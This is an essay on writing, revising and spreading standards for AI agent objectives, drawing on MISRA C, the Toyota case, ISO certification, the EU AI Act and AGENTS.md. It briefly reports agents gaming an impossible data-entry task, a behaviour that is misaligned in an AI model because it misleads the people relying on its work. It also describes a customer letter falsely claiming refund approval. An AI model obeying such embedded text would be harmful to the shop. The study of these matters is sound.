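The Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI's root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the developer (here, the deployer) and then those from the user. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that the model can drop when they don't suit the context.

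Quoted text, attachments and the output of tools have no authority of their own. If a customer attaches a letter that reads "Head office has approved a full refund", the complaints agent should treat it as information, not an order.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also generally trust Anthropic most, then the deployer (called the operator), then the user, though the ranking is not strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and follow an unusual instruction if there is probably a legitimate business reason for it. Operators can narrow or widen Claude's default behavior within Anthropic's limits, and decide how much freedom their users have.

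Operators cannot remove some protections for users. For example, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. An agent built on Claude should warn the customer with the sparking kettle even if the shop has told it never to discuss product safety. The owner should still send such complaints to staff, because a model trained on a document does not always follow it.

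These documents still leave the shop's owner to set the limit, name the duty manager and decide what counts as proof of damage. If the shop's instructions set a €50 limit and a customer demands €80, the limit takes priority under either ranking. If the owner never set a limit, the model has to guess what the owner would have wanted.

Published tests are a poor guide to how well models follow these documents in ordinary work. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* used scenarios that forced a choice between two values, so a deployer can learn little from its results about how models handle routine refunds. A study by He and colleagues measured how much models disagree about the principles in Anthropic's constitution, but Anthropic has since replaced that text, and someone would have to repeat the test to learn whether the new version is clearer.

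### Revision intervals and new models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Sonnet 4 in May, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, an average of one new version every four months. The table uses this pace to estimate how many new models would be released in the time each issuer has taken.

| Guidance | Time taken | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, average gap between versions, May 2024 to December 2025 | 4 months | 1 |
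| NIST, from its request for comments on agent security to the summary | 4 months | 1 |
| MISRA C, from the 2023 edition to the 2025 edition | About 2 years | 6 |
| Anthropic's constitution, from the first published version to its replacement | 2 years 8 months | 8 |
| TS 22440, from registration to its earliest likely publication | 2 years 8 months | 8 |
| MISRA C, from the first edition to the second | 6 years 3 months | 19 |
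| ISO 26262, from the first edition to the second | 7 years | 21 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because a new version of the Model Spec may change only a few passages, and NIST's summary reports what people said but doesn't give rules to follow. NIST also took from 14 May to 2 November to publish the findings of a single workshop, according to its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

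Still, the table shows that companies are not always faster than committees. Anthropic took about as long to replace its constitution as ISO/IEC will have taken to produce TS 22440, if the series appears at the start of 2027. OpenAI has revised its document about as often as new models appear, which helps keep it current but gives deployers more to read.

How often guidance needs revising depends on how well it survives a new model. Suppose a piece of advice has a probability s of still working after each release. The chance that it still works after n releases is

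sⁿ

Take a prompt-writing tip with s = 0.8 and a rule about naming an approver with s = 0.99. After the eight releases that TS 22440 would span, the tip has a 17% chance of still working, against 92% for the rule. To keep that chance at 90% or more, an issuer has to review the advice after at most

n = ln 0.9 / ln s

releases. For the rule, that is about ten releases, or roughly three and a half years. For the tip, it is less than one, so somebody has to test it again on every new model.

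The two values of s are guesses, but an issuer could measure them by taking the specifications from a trial of the guidance, rerunning them on each new model, and checking which rules still make a difference.

### What will last and what will age

The safest advice does not depend on how a model interprets a sentence. The owner should state limits, put the important ones in ordinary software, and name the person who can approve an exception. A €50 limit in the payment software works the same way whichever model submits the payment request. The owner will need to update the amount as prices rise, but this does not require a new edition of the standard.

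Advice that depends on the model can still last if it has worked on many models. For example, permission to skip an impossible data-entry task reduced gaming to a low level in every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. A rule that works on models from several companies is more likely to work on next year's models than one tested on a single model, though it may still fail.

Advice on prompt wording goes out of date fastest. OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 gives an example from the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's developers had told earlier models to be thorough when gathering information, which had worked well. GPT-5 already tended to gather information, so the same instruction made it search too much on small tasks, and the developers had to soften the wording. Advice on how long a context file should be, or where in the file to put a rule, could go out of date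 in the same way.

An issuer could publish two documents. A short standard would contain the lasting rules and change about every three years. A separate online list would contain tested wording, with the model, date and result beside each entry. When a company retires a model, the issuer would remove that model's entries. Separating the two documents would keep people from mistaking a tip that once worked on one model for a permanent rule.

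The issuer should keep a third kind of record, a growing list of known loopholes, because a new model rarely closes old ones. For example, customers will still split a large claim into several small ones. The issuer should remove a loophole from the list only when someone has shown that it no longer works.

### Whether model makers should set the norms

Model makers can change the model itself as well as issue guidance, whereas MISRA could tell programmers to avoid a dangerous feature of C but could not make the feature safe. For example, a model maker can train its next model to ask a person for help whenever an order record is missing. Every shop that uses the model will then benefit, including those that never read any guidance. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that such training can work, although it does not always carry over to new situations.

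These companies also see how agents fail across many customers, while a shop sees only the complaints it receives. They can publish a correction the same week, without holding a ballot.

The main argument against having model makers issue the guidance is their conflict of interest. A model maker usually earns more when customers use its models more, so it has little reason to recommend that a shop send every complaint about an electrical item to staff, or replace a model's judgement with ten lines of ordinary code, even though both are good ideas for the shop. When an agent loses money, people will also ask whether the model or the instructions were at fault, and the company that makes the model should not be the only one writing the rules for judging the instructions.

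Separate documents also cause practical problems for deployers. A deployer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic is called an "operator" instead of a "developer" and has to learn a different ranking with different exceptions. Either company can change its document without asking the deployers who built on it.

Model makers may soon have a more formal role in setting standards in the United States. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the president created the force after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies. The force will carry out an accord between the White House and six leading developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

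A joint organisation could at least give deployers one vocabulary instead of six. It would not remove the conflict of interest, and shops, banks and hospitals would need seats on it to have any influence. It would also need an outside check. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, keeps one by approving the manufacturers' engineers who act on its behalf.

AI developers have asked for outside guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, told NIST in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that agent security was still a young field and needed rigorous guidance. That request was about security, but the same companies could reasonably accept an outside author for rules on objectives.

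A consortium led by deployers looks best placed to write the short standard. Model makers should have seats but not a majority, and they are in a good position to supply most of the entries in the list of tested wording, provided someone else repeats the tests. ISO and IEC could adopt the standard later, once its rules have settled. Car software followed roughly this order, with work on ISO 26262 beginning about ten years after MISRA's 1994 guidelines. A government could pay for the start, as Britain did with SafeIT, because two retailers with the same problem may never learn of each other unless someone brings them together.

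## Get companies to adopt the guidance

Many carmakers adopted MISRA C after it came out in 1998, even though no American law required them to at the time. Customers, other standards, regulators, courts and sellers of checking tools have all given companies reasons to follow software standards. Guidance for AI objectives will need some of the same help, because a shop that gives its AI a vague objective like "Be fair with refunds" loses nothing right away.

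### Contracts passed down the supply chain

The best-measured example of customers spreading a standard is from outside software. It is ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards that ISO first published in 1987. To get a certificate, a company writes down its procedures, follows them, keeps records and pays an outside auditor, who checks that it has done so but does not judge the quality of the product.

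By the end of 2003, more than 500,000 sites had ISO 9000 certificates. European companies were the first to seek them in large numbers, and then often required them from their suppliers, including suppliers on other continents. In 2006, the management researcher Charles Corbett published evidence from surveys of over 5,000 firms in nine countries that the standard spread up supply chains in this way. Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson had reached a compatible result in 2002, using figures for 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They found that trade ties, governments and foreign multinationals all helped certificates spread from one country to another.

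Certification to a standard can spread faster than use of the standard. For a 2006 paper, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified firms in China about how far they used the standard in their daily work. Some firms followed it, while others mostly kept the paperwork ready for the auditor. The difference depended on what a firm's customers wanted, whether they monitored the firm, and what the firm expected them to do if it fell short.

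For the invented shop, the powerful customer might be an online marketplace that lists its products. The marketplace could ask every seller for a certificate in responsible AI, and many sellers would probably provide one. Or it could require a spending limit enforced by software, and test each seller's agent once a month by sending it a false claim. The second demand costs more to administer but is much harder to meet with paperwork alone.

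### References, approvals and sales talk

A standard can also spread because another standard mentions it. ISO 26262 strongly recommends a restricted language subset at every integrity level, and gives MISRA C as an example for C. A carmaker that writes ISO 26262 into a contract therefore steers its suppliers towards MISRA C without naming it. The supplier can choose another subset, but it would have to explain the choice, and most engineers would rather spend that time on other work.

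Aviation relies on regulators to get companies to adopt guidance. An airline cannot fly passengers in an airliner that the authorities have not approved. DO-178C is officially voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not follow it has to persuade the regulator that its own method is as good, so in practice manufacturers have little choice.

Tool companies have a simpler motive, which is to sell their products. When Perforce (2024) announced the results of its annual survey of automotive developers, it reported a sharp rise in the use of MISRA, quoted its own director of compliance on the growing importance of standards, and closed by describing two Perforce products that check code for MISRA violations. This marketing still helps spread guidance, because salespeople visit companies that regulators never will, and developers learn a rule better from a tool that marks the offending line than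 from a document.

Contracts, references and marketing all worked without a law requiring the standard, but aviation's approval system needed one. Liability is in between, because courts apply general law on negligence and defective products and treat a standard only as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### How uneven adoption was

In 2018, twenty years after the first edition of MISRA C, many engineers still worked without any such rules. Barr Group (2018) surveyed more than 1,700 professional designers of embedded systems, the computers built into products such as pacemakers and cars. Nearly 30% were designing something that could injure or kill people if it malfunctioned.

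| Practice | Share who did not do it |
|---|---|
| Regular code reviews | 43% |
| Regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change) | 41% |
| Complying with any safety standard | 38% |
| Using a static analysis tool | 33% |
| Following any coding standard | 17% |

It is unclear from the announcement whether these figures cover all respondents or only those with dangerous products. The difference matters because harmless products don't need a safety standard. The sample was also skewed, with 46% of respondents from North America, 33% from Europe and only 10% from Asia, where a great deal of electronics comes from. Barr Group also sells training and consulting on these practices and publishes its own coding standard, so it had an interest in finding that the industry falls short.

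One further result suggests that the gaps were concentrated in certain teams. Only about a quarter of the developers of safety-critical devices followed every recommended practice. If the percentages in the table apply to them, and if skipping one practice had nothing to do with skipping another, the share doing all five would have been

0.57 × 0.59 × 0.62 × 0.67 × 0.83 ≈ 0.12

or 12%. The real share was about twice that, so careful teams tended to be careful about everything and the rest tended to skip several practices at once. Barr Group saw little progress over the previous three years. Anyone spreading guidance for AI objectives should expect the same pattern: the first adopters will be the deployers who already test their agents and set limits, and who need the guidance least.

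Perforce's survey covers only the car industry, where the pressure to follow standards is stronger. Of nearly 600 respondents in 2024, 82% used a coding standard, 67% used a static analysis tool to help them comply, and 62% used MISRA. Perforce called the MISRA figure a 20% increase over the previous year, which could mean a rise from 42% or from about 52%. It credited new editions of the MISRA guidelines, but it had also recruited more people from the Asia-Pacific region that year, so the increase could reflect the change in respondents instead.

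In 2024, 82% of surveyed car developers used some coding standard. Oddly, that is no higher than the share among embedded designers of all kinds in 2018 (83%), though the surveys are too different for a real comparison. Still, "uses a coding standard" is a very weak claim that even Toyota could truthfully have made, because an in-house document about indentation counts.

### The Toyota case

In August 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota reached more than 100 miles an hour near San Diego while a passenger was on the phone with emergency services. All four people in the car died. The official explanation was that the wrong floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal, and Toyota recalled cars over floor mats and, later, over sticking pedals. But complaints about unintended acceleration went back to model year 2002, and some people suspected the software that opens the throttle. A NASA team investigated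 in 2010 and 2011.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* analyzes the 2005 Camry's engine software, which had about 296,000 lines of C, excluding comments. Toyota's engineers specified the software and a supplier, Denso, wrote it. The programmers had an 81-page document of coding rules, but most of it concerned naming and style.

The programmers generally obeyed Toyota's rules on tab characters, line length and indentation, but often broke some of the rules that guard against mistakes. For example, Toyota required every `switch` statement, which chooses between several cases, to include a default for values that fit none of them. At least 105 of the 343 `switch` statements had no default. An AI agent's instructions have much the same fault if they don't cover what to do when an order record is missing.

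NASA also checked the code against 35 MISRA C rules, chosen because its tool could test them. It found 7,134 violations across 14 of these rules. Nearly all of them (7,037) involved three rules about macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler replaces with longer code. Toyota said that its own rules were older than MISRA C, and estimated that it was following about half of the MISRA rules anyway.

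Michael Barr, of the company behind the 2018 survey, disputed that estimate as an expert witness for people suing Toyota. His team spent about 18 months with the source code in a secure room. According to Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the code contained more than 80,000 violations of the full set of MISRA C rules. Toyota's own document included only 11 MISRA rules, and the code broke five of them. The code also broke at least 32% of Toyota's own rules, which Barr attributed partly to Toyota's failure to follow through with its software suppliers. In other words, a contract had required the supplier to follow the rules, but nobody had made sure that it did.

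The figure of 80,000 violations does not show that Toyota's code was unusually bad. It works out to about 270 violations per 1,000 lines, and the ordinary commercial packages that Hatton checked had nearly 290, though the two counts used different tools and probably different editions of the rules. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) cites Toyota data on entertainment software that showed one major bug for every 30 rule violations. Applied to the Camry, that ratio would give some 2,700 major bugs in the engine software, which mostly shows the danger of applying a ratio from one project to another.

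#### The theory about the crash

NASA found no cause of unintended acceleration in its static analysis. It also modeled the software's logic and found several potential problems, but these would occur only with unrealistic delays, and NASA could not connect any of them with acceleration. The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, then announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

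That went further than the engineers had. Koopman, who also testified against Toyota, points out that NASA had limited time and information and did not exonerate the system. NASA did not analyse the software in a second chip that monitored the main processor. It also believed the main processor's memory had a protection against corrupted data that the 2005 model did not have.

Barr's theory depended on that missing protection. The Camry's software consisted of 24 tasks that took turns on one processor. One of them, called "Task X" in the public documents, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran most of the safeguards against a wrong throttle position. A single corrupted bit could stop Task X, which would stop most of those safeguards and could leave the throttle stuck where it was. A separate timer was supposed to restart the processor when software failed, but it did not detect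 when Task X stopped. Vehicle tests confirmed that the driver could lose control of the throttle this way. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped, a safeguard would act only after the driver released the brake completely, which few people would think of doing in a car that is speeding up.

Corrupted bits are rare in one car but not in a large fleet. Koopman assumes 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, 430,000 Camrys from one model year and an hour of driving a day:

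430,000 × 365 × 0.2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 31 faults a year

That is about one every 12 days. Safeguards would catch some of them, and the inputs are approximate, so the calculation makes the theory plausible but doesn't show that this happened on any particular road.

#### What the verdict established

In October 2013, Toyota went to trial in Oklahoma over a 2007 crash involving a 2005 Camry. The crash injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs cited 150 feet of skid marks as evidence that she had been braking against an open throttle. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, but continued to deny that the throttle system was defective.

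In an American civil trial, the plaintiffs need only show that their account is more likely than not. Barr conceded that nobody could identify the defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. So the jury accepted that defects in the throttle system had probably caused the crash, but no one proved which defect did it or that a MISRA violation was to blame. Two of the MISRA rules are relevant to Barr's theory. One bans functions that call themselves, which can use up memory and corrupt the data next to it, and the other requires a program to check the error codes it receives. The thousands of violations involving macros have no known connection with the crash.

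Toyota's larger payments were separate from this verdict. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into the concealment of problems with floor mats and pedals. A $1.6 billion settlement in 2012 compensated owners for economic losses, and Toyota denied those claims.

MISRA's guidelines had no legal force in the United States, but they mattered because courts commonly ask whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, and following accepted practice is one sign of it. MISRA had published an account of accepted practice in 1994, and a jury could compare Toyota's practice with it. A published standard for AI objectives would let courts make the same kind of comparison, even if hardly any deployers had adopted it. But liability is slow, and the Toyota verdict came six years after the crash. Because of the settlement, no higher court reviewed the arguments.

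### What compliance with a European standard buys

In the European Union, a company can establish that it complies with some laws by following a standard, which is a more definite benefit than a better position in court. The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a particular law. If the Commission approves the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes "harmonised". Manufacturers that rely on it are then "automatically deemed compliant" with the part of the law it covers. They may comply in another way, but then have to demonstrate compliance themselves, much as an aircraft manufacturer does if it doesn't use DO-178C.

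The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses this system for high-risk AI, such as tools that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. It has gone badly so far. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

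The delay was one reason the European Union postponed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the duties for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery.

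The first standard was ready that same month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A week later it was still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the rest were in development. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore gets the benefit only for quality management and has to work out for itself how to meet the other requirements, including those on risk management and human oversight. It won't need the benefit for more than a year.

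By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the one the shop's agent runs on. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but signing the code does not give them the same legal presumption.

Some people object to private organisations writing these standards, which fill in the details of a public law. A complaint about this led to a 14-month inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. The inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. People who draft guidance for AI objectives could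 avoid a similar dispute by publishing their drafts and their names from the start.

#### The duty that names the objective

Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in their technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. For a system trained with a reward function, this plausibly means writing down the function and justifying its weights. If a hiring tool's objective led it to favour candidates who resemble past recruits, its provider would have to disclose that to a regulator.

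But a provider can document a bad objective. The duty to document also falls on providers, although deployers make many of the mistakes in this field, and it covers only high-risk systems. An agent that answers complaints about broken mugs is not high-risk, so the AI Act requires little more of the shop that owns it than telling customers they are dealing with a machine. If the shop let the agent decide who may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, and the stricter rules could apply.

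### Certificates, insurers and buyers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the closest AI equivalent of ISO 9000. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify against it. Large suppliers such as Amazon Web Services (November 2024) and Anthropic (January 2025) were among the first to get certificates. They sell to banks and governments that like to see certificates, so their example is weak evidence of what a shop will do. The standard is becoming easier to use outside the English-speaking world, since it now exists in German, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*.

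The standard includes controls for specifying and documenting an AI system's requirements and for keeping to its intended use, so an auditor could ask to see the complaints agent's instructions. But the auditor would mainly check that the shop has a process for writing and approving them. An instruction as vague as "Be fair with refunds" might well pass if the owner had signed and dated it. Compliance could easily become a formality, as it did at the Chinese firms that followed ISO 9000 only on paper. A certificate also brings no presumption of conformity in Europe, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

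Insurers have more reason to care about the content, since they pay for the mistakes. So far, one of the industry's clearest responses has been to limit cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion gives the shop a reason to worry but no guidance on what to improve. An insurer that does offer cover could be more useful by asking how much the agent can pay out in a day and what stops it from paying more. If code in the payment software caps payouts at €500 a day, the insurer knows its largest daily loss from refunds and can set a price. If the only limit is a sentence in the prompt, the insurer should charge more or refuse cover.

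Buyers can ask suppliers for the instructions they give their AI models. A US executive order of July 2025 on political neutrality in the government's language models required federal agencies to write conditions into their contracts with suppliers. Suppliers can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. People disagree sharply about the order's purpose, but it shows that a customer with enough money can make a model's written objectives part of a sale. The same clause could cover spending limits and the handling of missing records.

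### When a customer sues over what an agent promised

A Canadian tribunal has dealt with a case similar to the invented shop's. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. This was wrong, as another page on the website made clear, and the airline refused to give Moffatt the reduction.

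Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, and in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that a deployer would be unwise to count on a different result.

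The tribunal did not examine how Air Canada had instructed the chatbot, because a wrong answer and a customer who reasonably relied on it were enough to hold the airline liable. This is good for customers, but it gives deployers no guidance on how to make their chatbots accurate.

The sums involved are also too small to change much. Suppose the shop's agent makes a false promise worth €50 in 1 of 100 complaints, and 1 of 50 disappointed customers goes to a tribunal. The expected cost per complaint is

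€50 × 0.01 × 0.02 = €0.01

At 100 complaints a day, liability would cost the owner €365 a year, even if every customer who sues wins. An owner who values a week of work at more than that has no financial reason to spend it rewriting the instructions. Liability has a much stronger effect where a single failure can kill someone, as at Toyota, or where thousands of customers with the same small loss can sue together.

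### Which levers reach the objective specification

Most of these pressures apply to the organisation or to the harm its AI causes, and only some apply to the text that specifies the AI's objectives. The table applies each pressure to the complaints agent, or to a high-risk system where the law does not cover the agent.

| Lever | What the outsider looks at | Does it reach the objective? |
|---|---|---|
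| ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 | Whether the company has a process and keeps records | Only as a document that must exist |
| AI Act, Annex IV | What a high-risk system optimises for | Yes, but not for an ordinary shop |
| Liability | The harm, and whether the company took care | Indirectly, and years later |
| Insurance | The largest possible loss | Yes, if the insurer asks about limits |
| A buyer's or marketplace's contract | Whatever the contract names | Yes, if it names limits and tests |
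| A checking tool | Each instruction, as the author writes it | Yes, for rules that software can check |

Contracts and tools look like the best place to start, because neither has to wait for a legislature and both can deal with individual instructions. They also support each other. A marketplace is more likely to demand something that it can verify in a minute, and a tool company is more likely to build a checker when a large buyer demands it. The guidance could help by including a clause that buyers can copy:

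> The supplier shall list every limit on what the agent may do, state what enforces each limit, and allow the buyer to test any of them without notice.

The final condition matters most. Denso's programmers had 81 pages of rules, and more than 100 of their `switch` statements still had no default.

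## Reach small teams and developers in every country

Unlike a carmaker, the owner of the invented shop has no safety engineers and no customers who ask for proof. Most people who set up AI agents are probably more like the shop owner, so guidance for AI objectives has to work for someone who will never take a course on functional safety or meet an auditor.

The number of developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, gives a rough idea of how many people the guidance might need to reach. Panto's *GitHub Statistics 2026*, a software vendor's summary, puts it at more than 180 million by late 2025, up from 100 million in 2023. About 36 million joined in 2025, including 5.2 million in India, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026). By April 2026, India had 27 million developers on the site and supplied one in seven new developers worldwide, more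 than any other country, according to IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026). These figures include students and people who signed up once, but they miss anyone who sets up an agent through a web form, as a shop owner might.

Many of these developers already use agents. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects used them. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as ubiquitous in its sample of new projects.

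Nobody seems to have counted how many of these developers lack both safety training and a customer who demands a certificate. The closest substitute is a count of projects that give their agents any guidance. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026) estimated that only 21.7% of 116,211 projects with agent activity had any of the guidance mechanisms they looked for, which leaves about 91,000 with none. Among the 2,807 most popular projects, 65.3% had at least one.

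Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found a similar trend among projects with at least 1,000 stars. In the lowest star band, 23.2% of projects had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, compared with 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars. Researchers mostly study popular projects, whose developers need the guidance least.

### What a standard costs a small team

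ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on AI and functional safety, sells for about €190 to €240. A carmaker can easily afford that, but for the shop it equals four or five wrong refunds of €50. The owner would learn only after paying that the report contains no procedure for writing an objective.

Europe's highest court has made some standards easier to obtain. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?*, the court reasoned that such standards form part of EU law once EU legislation incorporates them, so people should be able to read them free of charge.

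The standards bodies read the judgment more narrowly. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) points out that the judgment leaves their copyright intact. A developer may therefore be able to read a harmonised standard but still need permission to spread it by translating it or building its text into a tool.

The ruling also covers little of what an AI deployer would want to read, because the EU's AI Act had only one harmonised standard in October 2026. TR 5469 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not harmonised, so their publishers can still charge for them. SBS (2024), which represents small businesses in European standards work, warned that free access must not harm small firms' participation. That could happen if standards bodies made up for lost sales by charging people to attend meetings. Guidance for AI objectives could avoid this dispute if it were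 published under a free licence that allows translation and copying.

Assessment can cost more than the document. Suppose an outside assessor charges €1,000 a day and needs three days. The shop can accept 1 wrong refund in 100 complaints, which loses it at most €50 a day, so the €3,000 assessment would cost as much as two months of those mistakes. The owner could instead check 300 of the agent's decisions in about ten hours. Small teams need tests they can run themselves, and should need outside assessors only for agents that could injure someone or lose far more money.

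### How engineers brought MISRA C to Japan

Translation is the obvious remedy for the language barrier, but in Japan it was only the start. The Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan (JSAE) published translations of the first two editions of MISRA C. Engineers still had to work out what the rules meant, so in 2002 some of them formed the MISRA-C Study Group. 池田, in *組み込み開発者におくる MISRA‐C:2012 日本語版解説書ができるまで*, a talk by a member from the car-parts maker Denso (the surname is read Ikeda), describes its three phases:

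| Edition of MISRA C | Years | Companies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2002–2004 | 23 | 28 |
| 2004 | 2004–2006 | 31 | 35 |
| 2012 | 2013–2015 | 16 | 18 |

The third phase took about 8,000 person-hours, or roughly 50 for each of the 159 guidelines. Members wrote explanations in their spare time and reviewed one another's in teams of three, over three rounds. Some lost sleep, and others hurt their backs sitting for long hours in floor chairs.

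The group gave each rule a short statement of the risk behind it. For example, MISRA C bans code that can never run, and the group decided that the real danger was that code the program needs, such as a safety routine, may have become unreachable by mistake. A programmer who sees only the rule might delete the code to tidy up, but one who understands the risk will investigate it first.

Japanese engineers also changed the standard. A draft of the 2012 edition had a rule that every extended character in certain names must correspond to one universal character. A member pointed out that East Asian characters do not always have a single code, and that the rule would not work in a language with tens of thousands of characters. MISRA dropped the rule before publication.

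Japan also contributed guidance on exceptions to MISRA C's rules. JSAE's *自動車用C言語利用のガイドライン(TP01002:2006)の運用レポート* (2014) set out reasonable grounds for deviating from the 2004 edition. Two years later, MISRA published fuller guidance on deviations. In a foreword to *MISRA C 組み込みプログラミングの高信頼性ガイド*, the guide to the 2012 edition by MISRA-C研究会 (the MISRA C Study Group), MISRA's project manager thanks Japanese industry for helping to define that approach.

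Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) wrote a coding guide for companies outside the car industry, in cooperation with MISRA, and distributed more than 30,000 copies. According to the Study Group's guide, the IPA guide is slightly less strict than MISRA C.

This is a good model for adapting rules, but it was slow. MISRA published the 2012 edition in March 2013, and according to the Study Group, no Japanese translation had appeared six years later. The preface to the group's printed guide is dated April 2022, a year before MISRA replaced the edition. A language model could now draft a translation in minutes, but the group spent most of its effort on what the rules meant, and someone would still have to check the meaning.

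The group's members also worked for companies such as Denso, Hitachi and Yazaki, whose customers often demanded compliance. Small teams lack that pressure, and no customer asks the shop's owner to spend 50 hours on a rule.

China has relied on its national standards body to adopt international standards. GB/T 20438 is a direct translation of IEC 61508. Its first edition came out in 2006, eight years after the original, and its second in 2017, seven years after the original's second edition. GB/T 34590 adapts ISO 26262 with modifications, and its delay fell from six years for the first edition to four for the second. China has since moved from adopting such standards to helping lead an international project on AI safety in vehicles.

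The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 without changes in 2024, the year ISO and IEC published it. Adoption was fast because many Indian engineers work in English and nobody had to translate or revise the text. But the unchanged text adds no local examples, so Indian teams get a report with the same gaps as the original.

### A file format that needed no committee

AGENTS.md spread much faster than any of these standards. According to Socket's *AGENTS.md gains traction as an open format for AI coding agents*, the idea appeared in May 2025, when developers were tired of maintaining a separate instruction file for each agent. Several tools supported the format by July. OpenAI released it in August, and by December more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

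The foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, took over the format that month. The format's project page, Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*, lists 293 contributors from 119 organisations. Boysel's *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (2026) found that AGENTS.md depends less on a single organisation than many other agent projects do, although Boysel wrote it for the foundation that hosts the format.

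Developers adopted AGENTS.md without waiting for every tool to support it. Zarzycki found that 73.7% of popular projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md, compared with only 17.1% of those that have adopted them since May 2026. Most of this shift took place before Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026. Of the 2,388 projects with both files, 1,540 use CLAUDE.md mainly to point to AGENTS.md.

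The format could spread this quickly because it is free, plain text with no required headings, and a developer can write a valid file in a minute. The sample at the top of the AGENTS.md site gives three setup commands and three points of code style, including "Single quotes, no semicolons", but no limits on what the agent may do.

As a result, projects use the same file name but share few norms. They disagree, for example, about whether an agent should reveal its part in the work. Zarzycki found that among projects with rules on commit messages, more forbid crediting the AI than require it, while among those with rules on pull requests (proposals to merge a change), more require disclosure than forbid it. Instruction files within a project can also conflict. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* compared 386 pairs of matching sections from files in the same project,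 and 16.1% gave divergent guidance. The AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of the mapping application Dawarich, for instance, specify different tools for formatting code.

Still, guidance on limits could go in AGENTS.md, where tools already insert text. Claude Code has a command that drafts the file, and Zarzycki found the command's standard opening line in 692 of 5,998 sets of instructions. Next.js, a framework for building websites, inserted its own warning in 44 of them. If the Claude Code command also added a heading for limits, it would reach thousands of projects whose developers have never read a standard.

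### Templates and permissions that start strict

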